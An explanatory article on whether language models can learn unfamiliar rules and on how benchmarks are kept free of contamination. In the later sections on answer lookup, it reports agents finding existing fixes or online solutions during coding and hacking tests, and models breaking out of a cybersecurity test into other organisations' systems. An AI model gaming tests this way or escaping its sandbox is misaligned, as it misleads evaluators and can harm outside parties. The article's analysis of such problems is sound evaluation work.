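| The full rules, with a check that the model understood them | It lacked information | It can't apply rules that it can state |
| Solved examples | It needed practice | It can't learn the task from a few examples |
| A way to run code or keep notes | It struggled with long calculations or with memory | It probably has the wrong method |

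Researchers also need to give people the same task and instructions. If people fail too, the task may simply be hard. Wu and colleagues expect that people could manage the new rules with enough time, but they did not test any people.

The explanations differ partly in degree. With enough practice, anyone can learn to add in base 9, and so can a small neural network that has no general idea of addition. The amount of practice a model needs is therefore more informative than whether it eventually succeeds. By this measure, GPT-4 had a fairly general method for base 8 and a much less general one for base 9.

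### Translation from one grammar book

The Kalamang language has almost no text on the web apart from a grammar book. The benchmark Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB) tests how well a model translates between Kalamang and English when given that book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the material also includes a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences.

The book contains both grammatical explanations and translated examples. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, testing Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 sentences. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with the reference translation in short runs of letters and words.

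| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all the book's benefit comes from its examples. For translation into English this is convincing, since adding the explanations to the examples did not help. For translation into Kalamang, using the whole book scored 3.6 points more than using its examples alone. The paper reports a gain of 0.7 points because it compares the book with examples that include a word-by-word analysis. That analysis contains grammatical information, so the explanations may have helped a little.

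The explanations alone doubled the score compared with no material, but the word list did better. Some of the explanations' benefit may therefore come from the Kalamang words they quote. Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model on the book's examples. When translating into Kalamang, it came within 0.2 points of Gemini given the whole book, so Gemini's much broader training gave it hardly any advantage here.

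The comparison with people is weak evidence of a failure to learn from instructions. Aycock and colleagues point out that MTOB's human translator may have learned from the examples during the test. The grammar book is also written for linguists, not for people learning the language. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and the training data of newer models may include the book. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because later work often uses a shorter extract. *SIEVE* (2026), for instance, uses one of about 50,000 tokens.

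### Esoteric programming languages

Programmers have invented some languages mainly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract 1. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 problems in five such languages and in Python and JavaScript. The problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests for its problem.

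The top models solved every problem in Python. The best result in an esoteric language was 11.2 per cent, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, where the program is a two-dimensional grid and execution can move in any of four directions. GPT-5.4 solved nine of the 20 easy problems, in runs where models could revise their programs up to five times after seeing the interpreter's errors. No model solved a harder problem in any of the five languages. The prompts included documentation for the language, and adding three solved programs as examples raised scores by less than 1 point on average.

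By the tests in the table of help, this looks like a lack of skill. Sharma and Chopra attribute it mainly to how little code in these languages exists for models to learn from. Their own figures fit this only loosely:

| Language | Public GitHub repositories | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 |
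| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 |

Models did best in Befunge-98 even though it has fewer repositories than Brainfuck or Whitespace, so how a language works seems to matter at least as much as how common it is. All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can, but the program may be longer or more awkward. Multiplying two numbers, for example, takes one symbol in Python and several nested loops in Brainfuck.

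The types of error are more informative than the scores. GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 usually ran, but many gave wrong answers. In the other three languages, 70 to 100 per cent of its attempts failed before running. In its Shakespeare programs, for example, characters spoke before the program had introduced them. The prompt included the documentation, so these errors are failures to follow written rules and are harder to blame on difficult algorithms.

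The study did not test human programmers, who might also solve few of these problems in five attempts. A fairer test of unfamiliarity would use an invented language as convenient as Python but with different rules, such as Wu and colleagues' version of Python in which list indices start at 1. Researchers could also let the model write a Python program that translates simple code into Brainfuck, as a programmer might. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, so the scores may well be out of date.

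### Games without instructions

François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks test how well a system copes with puzzles it has never seen. In the first two, a system works out a rule from a few examples. The third, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the aim by choosing actions and seeing how the picture changes.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), if people need h actions for a level and the AI system needs a, its score for that level is

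(h/a)².

A system scores 1 per cent if it takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10. *VISTA* (2026), which describes an agent for these games, adds that unfinished levels score zero and that a system can earn up to 115 per cent by using fewer actions than people. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed to learn the rules or that it learned them slowly. If all levels counted equally, a system would score about 63 per cent either by finishing every level with 26 per cent more actions than people or by matching people on 63 per cent of levels and failing the rest.

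Early results were poor. In March 2026, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded that AI systems "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In December, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, again with an adapter.

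The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ because of memory. The standard software keeps only the notes a model chooses to write down. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning preserved, that model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first.

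Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference to the test software (the harness). This is a fair explanation of the 37-point gap, but the model still has to discover the rules of each game because the adapter does not supply them, and human players also remember their recent thoughts. The higher score is therefore the better measure of whether GPT-6 Astra can learn unfamiliar rules, while the lower one is more relevant to people whose software discards the model's reasoning.

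Unlike the other tests, ARC-AGI-3 has a human comparison. ARC Prize tried the games on people and found that they could solve all of them. It is less clear how much practice the models had. Twenty-five of the games are public, and developers could generate many more in the same style. Narrow practice can raise scores on this kind of puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes a model with only 7 million parameters that scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. A model that small can't have much general knowledge, so it almost certainly relied on training with similar puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's score comes from games that are not public, so it still had to learn their rules, but the format may have been familiar.

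A game can also be hard for reasons other than its rules, such as the need to interpret pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) therefore recreates the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. The text versions match the originals only roughly, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. The benchmark also tests models on games whose rules are stated, which separates discovering the rules from using them.

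Progress on ARC-AGI-2 has been just as fast. The winning score in the ARC Prize competition, which limits computing power, was 24.03 per cent in 2025. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25 per cent.

### Problems nobody had solved

An unsolved problem has no published answer for a model to memorise. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that in any network that stays connected when any single link is removed, some collection of loops covers every link exactly twice. In October 2026, OpenAI tried a model on about 4,000 mathematics problems, and it solved or made progress on 372. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

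These results show that language models can do more than retrieve known answers. In the formula for recalled items, c, the share of problems whose full solutions were in the training corpus, is zero. The models may have recalled many useful theorems and techniques, as mathematicians do, but producing a new proof also required combining them.

Researchers have to check that a problem was really unsolved. Sharma and Chopra cite a study that tried a Gemini system on 700 conjectures from a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system addressed 13 of them, but in 8 cases it did so by finding a solution already in the literature, which is useful but is retrieval. This risk is real for obscure problems but small for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had followed closely for more than a century.

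Solving an unsolved problem and adding in base 9 involve different kinds of novelty. The answer to an unsolved problem is new and very hard to find, but proving it follows ordinary rules, and the web contains many proofs. Adding in base 9 is easy but uses unusual rules, so success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a famous conjecture and still scored low on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software.

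These proofs also don't measure how reliable a model is when its input changes in ordinary ways. People hear about the successes without a count of the failures. OpenAI's run is more informative because the total number of problems is known, and about 9 per cent of them led to a solution or progress. But that rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose, and "progress" can fall well short of a solution. The failures are also hard to interpret, since some of the problems may be beyond any known method.

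Repeated attempts make the difference between ability and reliability larger still. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.01 on each attempt has a more than 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in K = 500 independent attempts. Mathematicians can tolerate 499 failures if they can recognise the one correct proof. Someone who asks a model to read a contract usually gets one answer and may have no easy way to check it. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, adding three-digit numbers in base 7, a small model was right on the first attempt 8 per cent of the time but solved 98 per cent of the problems at least once in 32 attempts.

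## Keeping a new test set unseen

An unsolved problem stops testing discovery once someone publishes the solution. Most test sets lose their novelty more gradually, and often nobody notices.

Suppose a research group writes 500 questions about contract law and puts them online with the answers. Web crawlers collect the page, and other people copy the questions into their own datasets and discuss them on forums. Anyone who tests a commercial model sends the questions to its developer's servers. If the benchmark becomes popular, developers write practice questions in its style. A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test.

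*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 MMLU questions, which gives an idea of how widely people copy test questions. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3 per cent of them, but a short answer can appear there by chance. For 13.8 per cent, the results also contained much of the question's wording. The search covered only short extracts from five results per question, so the true share of copied questions is probably higher.

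Keeping test questions private prevents only some kinds of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test based on published case reports. A model may have trained on the reports without seeing the test. It may also have learned of a discovery it is supposed to predict, practised on similar questions, or looked up the answer during the test. The paper concludes that privacy blocks only direct leaks of test items. This slightly understates the value of privacy, which also stops an agent from finding the question online, though the agent can still find the case report.

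### Marker strings and locked files

The easiest protection is a canary string, a long, unique code that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can remove any document containing it from their training data. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a LessWrong post, BIG-bench introduced the idea in 2022, and many later benchmarks included the same string.

A canary string keeps a test set out of training data only if developers filter for it. GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can all reproduce the BIG-bench string, so their training data must have contained it. This doesn't prove that the models trained on test questions, since blog posts about AI testing also contain the string.

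Google searches its training data for the text of benchmark questions rather than for the string. According to the LessWrong post, this method is weaker because it misses benchmarks that Google didn't think of. Someone with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger because it catches questions that people have copied without the string. Each method catches documents that the other misses, so developers could usefully combine them.

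A marker can also help to detect leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same string in its public files and in every private test item. It argues that the private items must have leaked if a model reproduces the string and its developers never had access to the public files. But any web crawl might include the public files, so they would be very hard to rule out as the source. A separate string for the private items would be more informative. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a less visible marker, a way of rewording questions that leaves a statistical trace in models trained on the reworded versions.

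Encryption keeps out crawlers whether or not developers filter their data. Ranaldi and colleagues locked Termite, their text-to-SQL test set, with a password so that it would stay "permanently fresh". They also printed the password in a footnote of their paper, because other researchers need it. The lock should prevent most accidental training, but it can't stop a developer from opening the files or a user from posting an unlocked copy. The team's own experiment also sent Termite's questions and databases to OpenAI's servers in readable form, though not the correct queries.

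### Private tests and regular replacement

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) built *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages. They keep its items private and publish only the scores, the method and some unused examples. They run the tests themselves, which means sending the items to the companies that provide the models. Where a company offers terms that forbid storing the items or training on them, they use those terms, but some companies offer no such terms. They don't replace the items, so each new model they test adds to the exposure.

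The companies receive the sentences without the answers. In the grammar task, a model has to classify each sentence as correct or incorrect, and Burkert and colleagues argue that working out the answers would take a professional linguist. A company could hire one, so withholding the answers mainly protects against accidental training.

A more secure option is to run the test where the developer can't see the questions. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that it would test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks inside a cryptographic "box", with partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Such testing requires the developer's cooperation. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that private testing can limit how often people test their models, and that its cost puts open-source developers at a disadvantage.

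Replacing the items on a schedule, as LiveBench does, limits how long a leak can affect scores. However, Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that the replacements soon enter training data too, and that a changing test makes progress harder to track. Running the same older models on the old and new versions of the test would show how much the difficulty had changed, if those models were still available.

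Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates the test items, so that anyone can produce a new set. This makes memorising particular items less useful, but it also gives developers an unlimited supply of practice questions in the same style as the test.

### A format that resists training

In a May 2026 position paper, Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but can't easily train on. The idea relies on the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. When a Transformer processes a prompt, each of its L layers computes keys (K) and values (V), two sets of numbers, for every token. The model stores them in a cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every token it generates.

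To start its answer, the model needs only this cache and h⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾, the next-to-last layer's output for the final token of the question. Ordinary training also needs the question's text, because the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. The benchmark's makers would therefore publish, for each question,

({K⁽ˡ⁾, V⁽ˡ⁾ for l = 1, …, L}, h⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾, Y),

where Y is the correct answer in plain text. The procedure has four steps:

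1. The makers run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and save these numbers.
2. They publish the numbers and the answers, but not the questions.
3. A tester calculates how to convert the anchor model's numbers into those of the model under test.
4. That model continues from the converted numbers as if it had read the question, and the tester compares its output with Y.

The conversion may introduce errors, and Al-Lawati and colleagues report that similar methods work best between models of similar design. Models that resemble the anchor could therefore score higher for reasons unrelated to ability. The files are also large. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 gigabytes, although compression could reduce this to about 350 megabytes. The format doesn't suit agent tasks, where each action changes what the model reads next.

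The format probably would not keep the questions secret. Researchers have recovered text from such caches, though Al-Lawati and colleagues say this is much harder with newer designs. A simpler attack would be to load the cache into the anchor model and ask it to repeat the question. If the cache holds enough information to answer the question, it probably holds enough to reproduce much of the question too. A developer could also train a model to produce the published answers directly from the saved numbers. The format would stop crawlers from collecting readable questions, but a password would also do that and is much simpler.

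### Looking up answers during the test

None of these measures stops an agent from looking up a solution that is already public. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reported on a search of the center's past test records. Agents had used online solutions in at least 0.3 per cent of attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and newer versions of the code in at least 0.1 per cent of attempts at SWE-bench Verified.

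Cursor, which makes programming software, found much higher rates with newer models. Naman Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro came from finding the existing fix, mostly on the public web. Scale AI had relied on software licences to keep this code out of training data, but a licence doesn't stop an agent from reading the code during the test.

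Cursor then removed the projects' change histories and blocked nearly all internet access:

| Test | Model | Normal access (%) | Restricted access (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7 | 54.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |

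Opus 4.8 could evidently have solved most of the problems without looking up the fix. The solutions it looked up account for about 55 of its 87.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but its score fell by only 14. Some of that fall could come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. That effect is probably small, since Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on either test. Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes its private benchmark, but its own model lost the most.

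*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web to answer medical questions. For 60 of 100 questions from the MedQA exam, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99 per cent with web search and 97 per cent without it, so the leaks probably added little to its score.

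The paper reports that leaks raised another agent's score by up to 4 per cent on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects. That figure seems to come from comparing the score on the full set with the score on the questions for which no search result pointed to a likely source of test items. The two groups may differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues detected an explicit answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, and those 3 could add at most 2 points to the score.

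On MedMCQA, an older medical benchmark, the same agent found answers to 24 per cent of the questions. It got 95 per cent of those right and about 85 per cent of the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks added about 2.4 points to its score, by the formula for recalled items, c(m − g).

Network access can inflate a model's score on an otherwise sound test. Angulo and colleagues therefore want testers to report, with each score, whether the model had network access and whether anyone checked the record of its actions. Isolation can also fail. They describe an incident in July 2026 in which models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into other organisations' systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, and accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

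### Secrecy and errors in the test

Secrecy also makes a test's mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers discovered the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and the wrong answers in BIRD because they could read the items. Burkert and colleagues had linguists check each other's work on M-GATE. They concede that some grammar judgements in Quechua and Guarani may still be open to dispute, but speakers of those languages can't identify which ones because the items are hidden.

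NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, suggests sharing solutions only on request and publishing records of test runs so that others can check them. But those records usually contain the questions and often the solutions, so publishing them exposes the test. It would be safer to let independent experts examine a sample in confidence, and to publish old items with their answers when replacing them.

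### Opening the training data

Another approach is to publish the training data and let the test be public too. Anyone can then search the corpus for the test's questions, rewordings of them, and the documents behind them. Spiesberger and colleagues did this and found a duplicate of every MBPP exercise in Olmo 3's training data. Such a search can also find practice material, like the K2 Team's IFEval-style documents, which hiding the test's items would not have prevented. Researchers can also check tests they write years later. But searching a whole pretraining corpus for matching meanings takes a lot of compute.

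A developer that keeps its corpus private could still search it for test items and report the overlap, as *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recommends. The most useful reports would describe the search method and give separate scores for items with and without a match. A general assurance that a test is uncontaminated is much weaker evidence. OpenAI said that GPT-4's results on a set of CodeForces problems were free of contamination, but a later check found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none from a more recent set.

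In a study by Angulo and colleagues, two people examined 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 5 per cent of these fully described their precautions against direct leaks. The two readers often disagreed, so this figure is approximate.

Developers of leading closed models usually describe their training data only in general terms. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic describing Claude 4's training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, private data from other companies, work by contractors, data from users who agreed to its use, and material Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic also mentions user data when describing the training data for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5.

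These sources suggest that developers keep the data private because publishing it could break contracts, expose users' conversations and help competitors. A developer could still report how many test items it found in the data. This is harder for private tests, because the owner would have to give the developer the items to search for, and the owner wants to keep them secret. A secure system like the one Google DeepMind is trying could in principle compare the test items with the data without revealing either.
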